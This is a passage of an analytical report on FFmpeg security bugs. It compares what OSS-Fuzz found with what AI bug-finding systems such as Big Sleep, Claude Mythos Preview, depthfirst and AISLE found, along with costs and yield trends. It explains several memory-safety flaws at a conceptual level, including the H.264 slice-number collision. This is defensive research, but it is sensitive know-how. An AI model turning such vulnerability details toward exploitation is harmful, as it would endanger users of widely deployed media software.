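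The Ut Video decoder had the same mistake twice. On 6 August 2025, Niedermayer fixed an uninitialised variable that mattered only for pictures one pixel wide. OSS-Fuzz later reported the same fault in the neighbouring function for interlaced video, and FFmpeg's history shows that he fixed it the same way. Anyone who understood the first mistake could have looked for the second in the source code, but the fuzzer had to trigger each one separately.

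A fix can also stop the reports without removing the bug. When OSS-Fuzz found that FFmpeg's AAC audio code was reading uninitialised memory, Niedermayer made FFmpeg fill that memory with zeros first. He wrote in FFmpeg's commit history that it would be good if the AAC code didn't read the memory at all, and that a fix for that is welcome. MemorySanitizer no longer reports anything there, so saturation in this case would partly reflect the silenced warning.

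### How old the bugs are

*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) covers 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. The median time between a developer introducing a bug and OSS-Fuzz finding it was five days.

*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) found a median of 324 days from a bug's introduction to its repair. Developers typically wrote a fix within two days of the report, so slow repair doesn't explain the difference from Ding and Le Goues's figure. The two studies dated the bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's record of when a test first began to fail, which can't go back further than the project's first OSS-Fuzz build. Keller and colleagues used the source code's history to find the change that had probably introduced the faulty lines, however old it was.

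They began with 44,102 reports but could trace only 8,114 bugs back to such a change. Of these, 47% predated the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. The lifespans also cover only bugs developers fixed. In Ding and Le Goues's data, 22% of the public bugs had no confirmed fix, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days.

Keller and colleagues also tested whether projects were running out of bugs. They fitted a straight line to each project's bug reports over time, and the line sloped down in 532 of 562 projects (94.6%). When they excluded bugs that existed before a project started using OSS-Fuzz, the line sloped down in only 278 of 536 projects (51.9%), about what would be expected by chance.

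This is good evidence that fuzzing uses up an old stock of bugs while developers keep adding new ones, but the percentages are less precise than they look. The second test seems to use only traced bugs, which would leave about eight per project, and it classified projects only by whether each line sloped up or down. A project whose supply of new bugs was shrinking slowly could easily have been misclassified.

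An earlier study attributed 77% of finds to recent changes. Keller and colleagues' figures imply 53%, but the two studies define new bugs differently. Neither percentage is specific to FFmpeg, which was already 16 years old when OSS-Fuzz began and may have had an unusually large stock of old bugs. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that the frequency of finds, the types of crash and the time to detection also varied with a project's programming language.

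FFmpeg has had plenty of new code. Coverity Scan's *FFmpeg/FFmpeg* (2025), a results page from a tool that looks for mistakes without running the program, counted about 1.6 million lines in March 2025. That is roughly three times the half-million or so that Google started with, although the two counts may not include the same files. Repairs can also introduce bugs. In May 2026, FFmpeg's developers copied a fix to an older release to restore something that an earlier change had broken. The earlier change was apparently a repair for a file that OSS-Fuzz had found was too slow to process in JPEG-LS, an image format.

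Old bugs also continue to turn up without obvious help from a new sanitizer. In May 2025, FFmpeg's developers copied a fix for the decoder of Sonic, an audio format, to release 4.2, from 2019. Certain files had made the decoder run far too long. Ding and Le Goues found that such timeouts took a median of 32 days to detect, and suggested that coverage guidance helps less in finding them because it often ignores how many times a loop repeats.

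Other old bugs turn up late because more frequent ones stop the fuzzer before it reaches them. In Ding and Le Goues's data, 11% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for frequency occurred often enough to block the fuzzer. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with four days for the others, although fixing them would have helped the fuzzer most.

### August 2025

Niedermayer did most of the work on FFmpeg's OSS-Fuzz reports. In July 2024, he explained that he had been alternating monthly between them and Coverity's results, so about a month's worth of OSS-Fuzz reports had gone unattended. By March 2025, FFmpeg's developers had fixed 2,144 of the 3,394 possible defects Coverity had listed, and 226 were outstanding. With most of the Coverity work done, Niedermayer expected the number of open OSS-Fuzz reports to fall.

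The following May, in *Fuzzer fixes*, Niedermayer (2025) asked anyone with spare time to help with the open reports that were already public. He wrote that this would let him get to other work, such as the next release, sooner.

On 6 August, Niedermayer (2025), in *fuzzer and security issues*, told FFmpeg's developers that a surge of new issues in recent days was affecting the release schedule "a bit". He asked everyone with access to the private security list or to OSS-Fuzz to help fix them. To avoid duplicating work, he asked them to first search the mailing list for the test file's name or check with him whether he was already working on the issue. People without access could write to him privately. Anyone who had OSS-Fuzz access but didn't use it would lose it.

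Two days later, Niedermayer reported that OSS-Fuzz had 57 open issues for FFmpeg, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. Several of the 17 already had fixes, and one was in libopus, a separate audio library. He wrote that the rate of new issues seemed to be going up, and that FFmpeg was now also getting fully AI-generated reports from Google's Big Sleep. This "continuous stream of security issues" was one reason version 8.0 was late.

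The 57 is a count of open issues, so it depends on how quickly people were fixing them as well as how quickly OSS-Fuzz was finding them. Some issues also aren't bugs in FFmpeg. In March 2024, for example, Niedermayer resolved a timeout in the decoder for ILBM, an old image format, by adjusting a threshold in the test program. He didn't explain the surge. MemorySanitizer may account for part of it, since so many of that month's repairs involved uninitialised memory.

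Bursts of bug discoveries are also normal in OSS-Fuzz. Ding and Le Goues found that many projects had long quiet periods between them. OSS-Fuzz makes the bursts larger by giving more machine time to the test programs that are currently reaching new code. A maintainer who watched only during a quiet period could easily conclude that fuzzing had finished.

Jurczyk's report in 2015 that his method had nothing left to find is compatible with Niedermayer's 57 open issues ten years later. A fixed test can run out of bugs to find while others keep turning up in the project, because people keep changing both the tests and the code. But we can't tell from the later finds how many bugs FFmpeg had left at either date, since nobody ran the 2025 tests on the 2015 code.

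The mailing list archive shows no reply to the August messages. But Michajlow did help on 9 August by writing fixes for three bugs OSS-Fuzz had found, in two audio decoders and the demuxer for LRC, a song lyrics format. A year earlier, Niedermayer had refused him access to FFmpeg's OSS-Fuzz reports because he had asked mainly to monitor them.

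## What AI systems found in FFmpeg that fuzzing had missed

The AI-generated reports that Niedermayer mentioned in August 2025 came from Big Sleep, a bug-finding system from Google DeepMind and Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero. Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source software, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Some were in FFmpeg and others in the image-processing program ImageMagick. Google kept the details private at first to give developers time to fix the flaws. One of Big Sleep's FFmpeg findings, in a decoder for a LucasArts game from 1995, led to the public quarrel that It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* describes.

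The security start-up Pwno reported another flaw in December 2025. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described what Claude Mythos Preview had found. In June, depthfirst, a company that sells automated security testing, published *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*.

| Finder | Published | Flaws found in FFmpeg | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | 2025 | 13, by depthfirst's count | None |
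| Pwno | December 2025 | 1 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No total given | About $10,000 |
| depthfirst's agent | June 2026 | 21 | About $1,000 |

Pwno reported its finding three days after a developer added the faulty code. The flaw never reached a release, and FFmpeg's developers publicly praised the researcher.

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on FFmpeg several hundred times. They explained one flaw in the H.264 video decoder in detail and mentioned more in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 code, "along with many others". FFmpeg 8.1 had already fixed three of these, apparently in addition to the one they explained. AddressSanitizer confirmed the findings, and the team hadn't yet found a false alarm. Anthropic also sent working patches, and FFmpeg thanked the company for them (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

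depthfirst had no access to Mythos. It wanted to know whether the models it could use would find the same flaws as Big Sleep and Mythos, and any that both had missed. Its agent confirmed its findings by producing inputs that triggered them. FFmpeg had reason to want such proof, because its security page warned of a spike in AI-generated false positives, according to VPNCentral's *21 FFmpeg zero-days expose media systems to remote code execution risk*. depthfirst wrote that eight of its 21 flaws had CVEs but listed nine, and VPNCentral also counts nine. AISLE's 21 valid FFmpeg findings, six of them with CVEs, came from a separate effort.

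### The slice number that meant "no slice"

H.264 video divides each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. FFmpeg smooths the edges of the blocks so that viewers don't see a grid. To do this it sometimes reads a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks are in the same slice, so it keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to.

The table also needs a way to mark positions that don't belong to any slice. The developers who added H.264 to FFmpeg in 2003 used −1, as C programmers often do to mean "nothing here". But each entry has only 16 bits and can't hold a negative number, so the −1 is stored as 65,535, the largest value that fits.

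FFmpeg counts slices in a separate 32-bit number, which can go far above 65,535, and nobody had set a limit. If a picture has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535, which is also the marker for a block that doesn't exist. When FFmpeg smooths a block at the edge of that slice, it compares the slice's number with the marker next to it and finds that they match. It then treats the nonexistent block as a real neighbour and writes outside the memory it has reserved.

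Real video uses only a handful of slices per picture, so the marker caused no trouble in ordinary use. The mistake became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers restructured the code around it. Carlini and colleagues count the vulnerability's age from then, which makes it 16 years old, although the marker was about 23. To notice the problem, the developers who chose the marker and those who later restructured the code would both have had to imagine a video that no camera produces.

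Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to an Anthropic figure quoted by PiunikaWeb. But the line runs in much the same way for a video with four slices as for one with five. If none of those runs came near slice 65,535, another five million similar runs wouldn't have found the bug.

Flipping bits mostly damages the slices a file already has. A better fuzzer can copy pieces of a file, and AFL, the coverage-guided fuzzer, keeps some files that repeat a step more often than earlier ones, but it treats all counts of 128 or more as the same. Going from 128 slices to 65,536 takes nine doublings, and AFL would not keep any of the files in between for having more slices. If one alteration in a thousand produced a clean doubling, the chance of nine in a row would be one in a billion billion billion. AFL's limit of 1 megabyte per file would also leave only 16 bytes for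 each slice.

The 16-bit table, the 32-bit counter and the marker are all visible in the source code, so a reader who notices that they are incompatible can work out which number causes the collision without having to reach it step by step. The H.264 flaw is therefore good evidence that a model can find bugs that fuzzing would be extremely unlikely to reach.

This finding is much weaker evidence that these bugs are dangerous. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the flaw "ultimately is not a critical severity vulnerability". An attacker can use it to crash the program and write a few bytes to the wrong place in memory, but they thought it would be hard to turn the flaw into a working attack.

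They also chose it, from everything Mythos had found, as one of three "particularly interesting" bugs to explain. To judge what AI usually finds in FFmpeg, we need to look at bugs that weren't chosen for being interesting.

### Ten less famous flaws

Anthropic publishes a short record, called a card, for findings whose disclosure window has closed. Ten of these cards cover FFmpeg flaws that received much less attention. Eight of the flaws are in parsers for obscure formats.

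Several of the mistakes are simple. A demuxer for TiVo recordings read a five-byte timestamp without checking that five bytes were left (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SJ7ZVBQB*). The decoder for GoToMeeting, which records online meetings, looked up an item in a list without checking that the list was long enough (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE*). The decoder for a sound format called FastAudio wrote past the end of its output (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6*).

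Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SC8JK49A* reports that FFmpeg's decoder for Dirac, a video format the BBC developed, reserved too little working memory. FFmpeg's developers fixed this mainly by reserving more. Niedermayer had used much the same fix in January 2012 for a bug that Google found in the decoder for Kega Game Video.

Other parsers had checks that didn't work. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVN0XWJM* describes a bug in the decoder for AGM, an obscure video format. The decoder builds the picture from the bottom up, but its check used coordinates that assumed it started at the top. The same mistake appeared twice in the source file, and the developers corrected both. In the demuxer for DHAV, a format for surveillance video, the check added 20 to a position in the file and compared the result with the end of the available data. The fix in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J* subtracts instead. The two tests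 are mathematically equivalent, but the addition can produce a number too large for the computer to hold, which makes the test give the wrong answer.

The last two of the eight are in audio decoders. The On2 AVC decoder multiplied a number from the file without checking that the result would fit, judging by the fix in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W*. The decoder for PSXC, a variant of the ADPCM format, accepted blocks of data that it couldn't divide equally among the audio channels. The fix in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7* adds a condition to an existing check.

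### Bugs within a fuzzer's reach

AI systems found at least seven of these eight flaws using test programs written for fuzzers, like those FFmpeg's developers have been extending since 2016. So fuzzers could already reach this code.

For five of the seven, Anthropic's cards include a log of the test program running one file once. The log would look the same whether Claude designed that file after reading the code or made thousands of random alterations and kept the one that worked.

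A fuzzer run by Claude, or by the people working with it, seems to have found the bugs in the two sound decoders, On2 AVC and PSXC. Anthropic describes the On2 AVC input as "fuzzer-generated", and three separate fuzzing runs reproduced the PSXC crash. Anthropic's original PSXC report also didn't explain what was wrong with the code. These finds are useful, but they aren't evidence that AI finds bugs fuzzers can't.

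OSS-Fuzz may have missed these flaws for years because it has to divide its machine time among FFmpeg's hundreds of parsers, and it gives more time to tests that are reaching new code. A decoder that got little machine time early on might have continued to get little. OSS-Fuzz may also have already found some of these flaws, which were still unfixed. FFmpeg had 57 open OSS-Fuzz reports in August 2025, and someone who can't see that private queue can't tell whether a bug is in it.

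Many other projects on OSS-Fuzz also have crashes left to find. Carlini and colleagues regularly test Anthropic's models on about 1,000 of them, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades, or about one for every 12 attempts. A handful were worse, and in ten cases it took complete control of the program. We can only guess where the FFmpeg cards came from, but it may have been a similar exercise, since most of them refer to fuzzing entry points and Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that took the same test, is credited on the TiVo card.

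### Code that fuzzers didn't run

The other two cards concern formats in everyday use. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6* covers a flaw that appears when FFmpeg copies subtitles from a Matroska (.mkv) video into a separate subtitle file. The code that writes the new file could read one byte before the start of the subtitle's memory. Claude reached the flaw through the ordinary FFmpeg program, without a fuzzing test.

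The subtitle flaw is in a muxer, and the fuzzing script quoted on FFmpeg's bug tracker excludes muxers. If OSS-Fuzz also excluded them, it could have run for another ten years without finding the flaw, even though the mistake was an ordinary one.

AISLE found a flaw in a similar place, the code that divides Dirac video into packets to send over a network. VulnCheck's *FFmpeg Heap Buffer Overflow in VC-2/Dirac RTP Packetizer* credits the discovery to Joshua Rogers, an AISLE researcher. The code takes a length from its input and copies that much data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. The invented caption parser has almost exactly the same mistake, which a crude fuzzer would expose in about six attempts if anyone pointed it at the right code.

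Much of depthfirst's list fits this pattern too. VPNCentral's table of the nine flaws with CVEs includes two in code that writes files, one in the handling of command-line options, and one in the library that resizes pictures. So at least four of the nine are outside FFmpeg's demuxers and decoders, where most of its fuzzing has taken place. The other 12 include flaws in network code, which the same fuzzing script also leaves out.

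The most serious of these network flaws, according to VPNCentral, is in the code that handles AV1 video arriving as a live stream. depthfirst showed that an attacker could use it to take control of the program. If FFmpeg's fuzzers weren't testing that code, the finding is evidence that AI systems search places where nobody has set up a fuzzer, but it does little to show whether AI is better than fuzzing at searching the same code.

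Code that no fuzzer has run still has its easy bugs, as all of FFmpeg did in 2012. The first AI search of that code should find many bugs, and the next considerably fewer. A large number of bugs from a first search of network code is therefore a poor guide to how many remain in a decoder that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years.

### Old mistakes and recent ones

The remaining card, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-CEP8Y9M0*, describes a bug in the demuxer for MPEG-TS, a format that television broadcasters use. The bug was about three months old. In December 2025 a developer had added a sensible check for damaged JPEG XS video, but put it in the middle of a function that passes a block of memory from one part of the program to another. When the check failed, the function stopped halfway, leaving both parts with access to the block. After one part released the block, the other kept using it.

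Anthropic suggested fixing the flaw by completing the handover before stopping. FFmpeg's developers instead let the function continue to the end with the data marked as corrupt. The flaw never appeared in an official release.

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz typically took five days to find a new bug, and this one had survived for much longer. Pwno's flaw was only three days old, so OSS-Fuzz might well have found it within the week.

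depthfirst also found a mixture of old and new. By its dating, two of the flaws with CVEs go back to 2003 and 2010, while another dates from July 2025. A fourth entered the decoder for VP9, a common format for web video, in March 2025. That last one is harder to explain as neglect. VP9 is popular and FFmpeg's developers can build a fuzzing test for any decoder, yet the flaw was there for about 15 months. The flaw from 2010 is in the MPEG-TS demuxer, and it survived both Google's campaign and nine years of OSS-Fuzz.

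These dates don't show how the ages of FFmpeg's bugs are distributed. Most of Anthropic's cards don't give a date for the mistake, and news reports favour the oldest flaws. Ages also vary with the starting point, which makes the H.264 flaw either 16 or 23 years old. But AI isn't only finding old bugs. Some of the flaws it found were introduced after FFmpeg's latest release at the time, and there will be more like them as long as developers keep adding code.

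### Are they a different kind of bug?

The published flaws involve missing checks, numbers too large for the space available and use of memory the program has already released. Fuzzers were finding memory errors of these types in FFmpeg long before anyone used a language model to look for them.

In *Twenty One Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the Hacker News thread about depthfirst's post, a commenter called zerobees cited Google's thousand fixes and argued that the new findings "should not be at all surprising", because fuzzers had always found a nearly inexhaustible supply of such bugs. If FFmpeg has this many bugs, almost any new tool will look impressive on it. This argument seems right about most of the list, but it is less convincing about the H.264 flaw, which fuzzers missed even though they repeatedly ran the faulty line.

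The bugs also look alike partly because of how people searched for them. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in part because AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically. A search built around AddressSanitizer would tend to leave out other errors that a model might notice, such as FFmpeg decoding some colours wrongly or ignoring a setting meant to restrict which files it opens.

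If bugs are classified by the conditions that trigger them, the H.264 flaw is a different kind, because a fuzzer would need many steps in the right direction with no sign of progress along the way. None of the ten cards describes a condition as hard to reach as slice 65,535. The DHAV flaw needs an extreme number, but fuzzers commonly try those on purpose. As far as the published descriptions show, a fuzzer with better tests or more time could have found most of the bugs on the cards.

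Claude also overrated the severity of some flaws. Outside firms reviewed eight of the ten flaws on the cards, agreeing with Claude's severity rating for five and lowering it for three, including the subtitle flaw, which went from critical to medium. Across 198 reviewed reports on all projects, Carlini and colleagues found exact agreement in 89% of cases. Eight cards are too few to show that Claude's ratings are less accurate for FFmpeg. Under FFmpeg's own guideline, a crash is low in impact, so its developers might have lowered some of the ratings further.

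### $10,000 against $1,000

depthfirst wrote that it had spent about a tenth of what Anthropic spent, and news sites such as HEAL Security repeated the comparison. But it compares two budgets without saying how many bugs each one bought. depthfirst paid about $48 per flaw. Anthropic gave no total for Mythos, so nobody outside the company can do the same sum. If Mythos found 20 flaws, each cost about $500. If it found 210, the two systems cost the same per flaw.

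The searches weren't equivalent either. depthfirst searched after FFmpeg had fixed some of the flaws Big Sleep and Mythos had found, which should have made its job harder. But it could read Anthropic's account of where Mythos had succeeded. It also counted a flaw in how FFmpeg handles command-line options, though an attacker who can choose those options often has considerable access already. A search limited to serious flaws in popular decoders would probably cost more per finding.

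It is also unclear whether Anthropic's $10,000 paid for the ten flaws reported on the cards. Carlini and colleagues gave that figure for several hundred runs over FFmpeg's source code, and the cards may come from separate tests of fuzzing entry points. Dividing $10,000 by ten would therefore not give a meaningful cost per flaw.

The cost of a successful run understates the cost of finding a bug, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed. Carlini and colleagues made this point about a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in the operating system OpenBSD. The successful run cost less than $50, but the whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000, although it also turned up several dozen other findings. Similarly, depthfirst's $1,000 would understate the full cost if the company had tried other searches of FFmpeg first, or had spent months improving its agent on similar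 programs.

The $10,000 was for running the model, and its biggest omission is probably people's time. Outside security firms check the findings of Anthropic's models and report them to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). Two of them, Ada Logics and Calif, handled eight of the FFmpeg cards, and the $10,000 presumably doesn't include their fees.

Checking depthfirst's 21 findings would cost about $1,000 to $10,500 at the hours and rates that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for Firefox. That is at least as much as the search itself cost. Someone then has to fix the bugs, and in FFmpeg that is often a volunteer whose time no one budgets for.

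Both companies also have a commercial interest in the figures, since depthfirst's post advertises its security agent and Anthropic charges for access to its models. The figures may still be accurate, but each company decided what to count as a cost.

Even taken at face value, $48 isn't obviously cheaper than fuzzing once was. Google's first round in 2012 used between 650 and 2,600 core-hours for each problem it found. Assuming a core-hour rents for 4 cents, that is $26 to $104 per problem. But those were the easiest bugs to find in FFmpeg, and fourteen years of repairs have removed them. Finding 21 new ones today would take much more fuzzing, and possibly no affordable amount would find the H.264 flaw.

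The low figures are more realistic for an attacker than for a defender, because an attacker doesn't have to pay anyone to write a careful report, prepare a patch or check that old files still play. An attacker may need only one exploitable flaw, and many people can afford a search costing $1,000 or even $10,000.

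## Whether AI's yield is already falling

If AI is running out of bugs to find in FFmpeg, repeating the same search at the same cost should turn up fewer new ones each time. Separate finders should also report the same bugs more often, because fewer are left. And the bugs they find should tend to have been introduced more recently, because most of the old ones will already have been fixed.

Each of these can have other causes. A company may find less because it spent less. Finders may find the same bugs because more of them are searching, and the typical bug may be younger because developers have just added a lot of code. Because the searches of FFmpeg published in 2026 used different models, budgets and targets, they can show whether people had stopped finding bugs but are much weaker evidence of whether AI was finding them more slowly.

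### FFmpeg after June

People continued to report flaws in FFmpeg after depthfirst published its 21 in June, although they may not all have used AI.

The security company JFrog found a serious flaw, CVE-2026-8461, in the decoder for MagicYUV, a format used in video editing. According to JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026), the company reported it on 13 May and FFmpeg released a fix on 17 June. JFrog also found a minor flaw in another decoder, dating from July 2022. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) partly credits AI in its headline, but neither InfoQ nor JFrog describes any use of AI in finding the MagicYUV flaw.

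InfoQ also wrote that the MagicYUV flaw had been in FFmpeg for 16 years. JFrog gave no age, and 16 years is the age of the H.264 flaw that Mythos found, so InfoQ may have confused the two. Debian's *CVE-2026-8461* lists a fix for FFmpeg 5.1, a series that began in 2022, so the flaw is probably at least four years old.

The MagicYUV flaw is good evidence that FFmpeg still had serious bugs after Big Sleep and Mythos had searched it. But Google or Anthropic may have found the flaw and not yet reported it, so it doesn't show that their systems missed it.

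AISLE, whose AI system had found 21 flaws in FFmpeg by July, announced seven more in August. These two batches account for 11 of the 15 flaws in Ubuntu's *USN-8716-2* (2026), a September security notice from another Linux distribution. At least two of the other four came from the researcher Adrian Junge. MITRE (2026), which maintains the public CVE records, credits Junge with one flaw in a video decoder called TDSC and another in a filter that fills part of a picture with colour.

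It's unclear whether Junge used AI. CVE records have a field for how someone discovered the flaw, but it contains "unknown" even in MITRE's *FFmpeg 2.1* (2026), which describes a flaw that AISLE found with AI.

A much larger batch of at least 46 FFmpeg CVEs followed, dated 9 November (stack.watch, 2026). Their numbers are consecutive, which suggests that somebody requested them together, but stack.watch, a website that collects CVEs, doesn't list who found the bugs or how. About a third concern encoders, the code that compresses sound and pictures. Another eight are memory leaks or failed assertions.

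| Finder | Reported or published in 2026 | New flaws | Did the finder use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | May | 2 | Not stated |
| depthfirst | June | 21 | Yes |
| AISLE | July | 21 | Yes |
| Adrian Junge | July | At least 2 | Not stated |
| AISLE | August | 7 | Yes |
| Not named | November | At least 46 CVEs | Not stated |

By late November, stack.watch had counted 187 FFmpeg CVEs for 2026, up from 26 in 2025 and no more than 64 in any earlier year since 2018. The average severity score barely changed, from 6.6 out of ten in 2025 to 6.5 in 2026. Part of the increase may come from people requesting CVEs for flaws that nobody would have registered before, but it is hard to conclude from these numbers that FFmpeg is running out of bugs.

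It is easier to argue that individual finders' yields were falling. Apart from AISLE's August batch and perhaps the November one, every row in the table is a different finder's first batch of the year. In the bounty programmes that Maillart's team studied, newcomers kept finding bugs after earlier hunters had slowed down. The table would look much the same if each finder had quickly found most of what its system could find in FFmpeg.

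### AISLE's second batch

AISLE is the only AI finder in the table to have published two batches. The first had 21 flaws, and in August AISLE put its total at 28 valid flaws, which leaves seven for the second. The number that received CVEs rose slightly, from six in the first batch to all seven in the second.

If we take the fall from 21 to seven at face value, Geer's frog calculation gives an original pool of about 32 flaws, with three or four left. Three or four is clearly too low for FFmpeg as a whole, which then received at least 46 more CVEs in November, although some of those concern code that was new in version 9.0 and others are minor. At most, the estimate describes the flaws AISLE's system could still find in the code it had searched.

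AISLE may also have searched different code each time. The July CVEs were in many parts of FFmpeg, including a subtitle demuxer, an audio decoder and the code that hands video to a graphics card. All seven August flaws are in code that handles network streams or writes container files. If AISLE turned to those areas in August, the second batch came mostly from searching that code for the first time.

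AISLE gave no cost for either batch, and the time between them is uncertain. It wrote that it had found all 28 flaws "in one month", beginning in late July. But MITRE lists one of the July flaws as public on 30 June, so AISLE must have started earlier.

AISLE was reporting flaws faster across all the software it searches. It claimed 279 CVEs in a 5 August post and more than 350 in the 27 August one. CVEs often appear some time after the flaws are found, so three weeks is too short to measure a rate. A company can also find fewer bugs in each program but report more in total by moving on to new programs, as the bounty hunters did.

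### Programs that AI had already searched

Outside FFmpeg, radare2 is the most useful case because its maintainer had already fixed the bugs found by one AI system when a second one searched it. Radare2 is a free toolkit for examining compiled programs, and like FFmpeg it parses many kinds of untrusted files. It has over a million lines of code, and its maintainer, who writes as pancake, had spent years testing it with fuzzers and AddressSanitizer.

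pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*, described getting early access to Daybreak, an AI security tool from OpenAI, and fixing all the bugs it found. In October, pancake applied to Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects. Two weeks later 372 reports arrived, and pancake tested them all without finding a false alarm.

A program that AI has already searched can therefore still have hundreds of bugs for another AI system to find. But the two searches were months apart and used different models and tools. pancake gave no cost for either search and no number for Daybreak's findings, saying only that Anthropic's scanner found "way more". Anthropic's reports also covered command injection, sandbox escapes and ways around a login, which a search for memory errors would leave out. If Daybreak looked mainly for memory errors, much of the second batch came from looking for more kinds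 of bugs.

pancake then used several AI models to look for similar mistakes near the reported ones, and the 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings. That is about three more for each report, although the total includes duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign. Even if half of the additions were duplicates, the follow-up would have found more than the scan did.

So Anthropic's scan had left many bugs in radare2 that AI could still find. We shouldn't expect elsewhere to find three more bugs for every one already found, though, because pancake searched code that was known to contain mistakes. Programmers often repeat a mistake nearby, as they did in FFmpeg's Ut Video decoder.

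Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic for attacks, is another parser that is heavily tested, with OSS-Fuzz and several sanitizers. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reported that the project had published 74 security advisories in several batches within a few months. The advisories came from several initiatives, so 74 isn't the yield of any one scan. The team had started scanning with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and later used models up to GPT-6.0, so a newer model could have kept the later batches large even if GPT-5.5 was finding less.

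The number of vulnerabilities found in Firefox rose steeply from one model to the next. Mozilla accepted 22 vulnerabilities from an earlier Anthropic model's 112 reports, then shipped fixes for 271 that Mythos had found in Firefox 150. But according to pancake, more than 100 developers worked for roughly two months in the lead-up to that release, so a better model wasn't the only reason for the increase. Counting what Mythos finds in Firefox 151 and later versions would better test whether the yield is falling, provided that Mozilla separated old flaws from newly added ones.

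Google's Chrome 149 had even more security fixes, but they don't help measure AI's yield. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* reports 429 fixes, a record for one browser release, alongside depthfirst's results, but notes that Google hasn't attributed them to AI. Google found 19 of the 22 critical bugs internally, but it could have used AI, fuzzers or ordinary code review.

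### Anthropic's slowing count

Anthropic's tally for all open-source projects appears to show a sharp fall in yield. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the tally since its launch in May. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) gave a total of 23,019 candidates, or unconfirmed findings. About three months later, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave a total of 26,153, an increase of only about 14%.

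Nobody can calculate Anthropic's yield from these totals without knowing how much it searched in each period. If it had searched as hard in the summer as in the spring, the totals would be strong evidence that its yield was falling. But by May it already had far more candidates than people could check, so it had little reason to keep producing them at the same rate. It might also have searched fewer projects in the summer, or merged some candidates that turned out to be the same bug.

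### How old the new finds are

AI was still finding very old bugs in FFmpeg in late summer. One of AISLE's August flaws dated from 2007, and at least three were at least nine years old. The subtitle flaw from July dates from FFmpeg 2.1, released in 2013, so it was in the code during the last months of Google's campaign, more than nine years of OSS-Fuzz, and the searches by Big Sleep, Mythos and depthfirst.

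Finds like these should have become rare if AI had nearly cleared FFmpeg of old flaws. But the flaw from 2007 was in a muxer, which fuzzers may never have tested, so it is weak evidence about the popular decoders. To tell whether old bugs are running out, we'd need to track the ages of bugs found in the same part of the program.

The flaws in the November batch are hard to date because only five of the 46 entries give the first affected version. One of those five flaws goes back to version 4.4, from 2021, and the other four began in version 7.1 or later, which makes them at most about two years old. Most of the other entries give only "through 9.0.2", which is compatible with any age, so the four recent flaws don't establish a shift towards younger bugs.

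The flaw from version 4.4 is in the decoder for ADX, an audio format common in video games. It was already there when AISLE found a different flaw in the same decoder in July. AISLE may have seen it and not reported it, because it can only crash the program. If not, AISLE's system missed it while finding another bug in the same small decoder, which suggests that repeating an AI search of the same code can be worthwhile.

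### Finding the same bug twice

Different finders have begun to report the same bugs. In June, Garrity noticed that developers had patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them. AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report. By late August, Garrity had counted 18 published findings that developers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic listed 202 fixed findings at the time, so if the 18 were among them, they made up about 9%.

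Some of the 18 may not be cases of two AI systems finding the same bug, because a developer may have found the flaw with a fuzzer or removed it by chance while rewriting the code.

Delays in reporting a flaw also make such collisions more likely. According to Anthropic's timeline, it logged the FastAudio flaw in FFmpeg on 26 March 2026 and its partners sent the report on 28 May. During those 63 days, anyone else searching FFmpeg could have found and reported the flaw. If Anthropic reports flaws more slowly, collisions will increase even in a program with nearly unlimited bugs. Garrity expects them to increase for this reason.

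Published lists hide much of the overlap between finders. Companies announce flaws as new, so they leave out any that someone else has already reported. Later finders also can't find flaws that developers have already fixed. depthfirst's 21 flaws and AISLE's 28 would have few in common even if the two systems were equally good at finding the same bugs. The formula that estimates a program's total bugs from the overlap between two finders therefore doesn't work on these lists.

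Anthropic also had many duplicates among its own findings. It lowered its totals in November because of them but didn't say how many there were. In late August, Garrity had found only two entries marked as duplicates. The increase could mean that Anthropic was finding the same bugs more often, or just that it had checked its old reports more carefully.

Garrity also counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed, and questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its reviewed findings were real. Maintainers of some projects, such as curl, had rejected most of what Mythos reported to them. But Anthropic's definition of "withdrawn" includes real bugs that somebody already knew about and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details. So the 245 could include many bugs that others had found first or hardly any, and they are weak evidence of false alarms.

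If Anthropic published all the repeated finds by one system, anyone could use them to apply the Good–Turing estimate. But Anthropic's reviewers remove many repeats before anyone writes a report, so most of the duplicates that reached maintainers are ones the reviewers missed.

### Finding the H.264 flaw again

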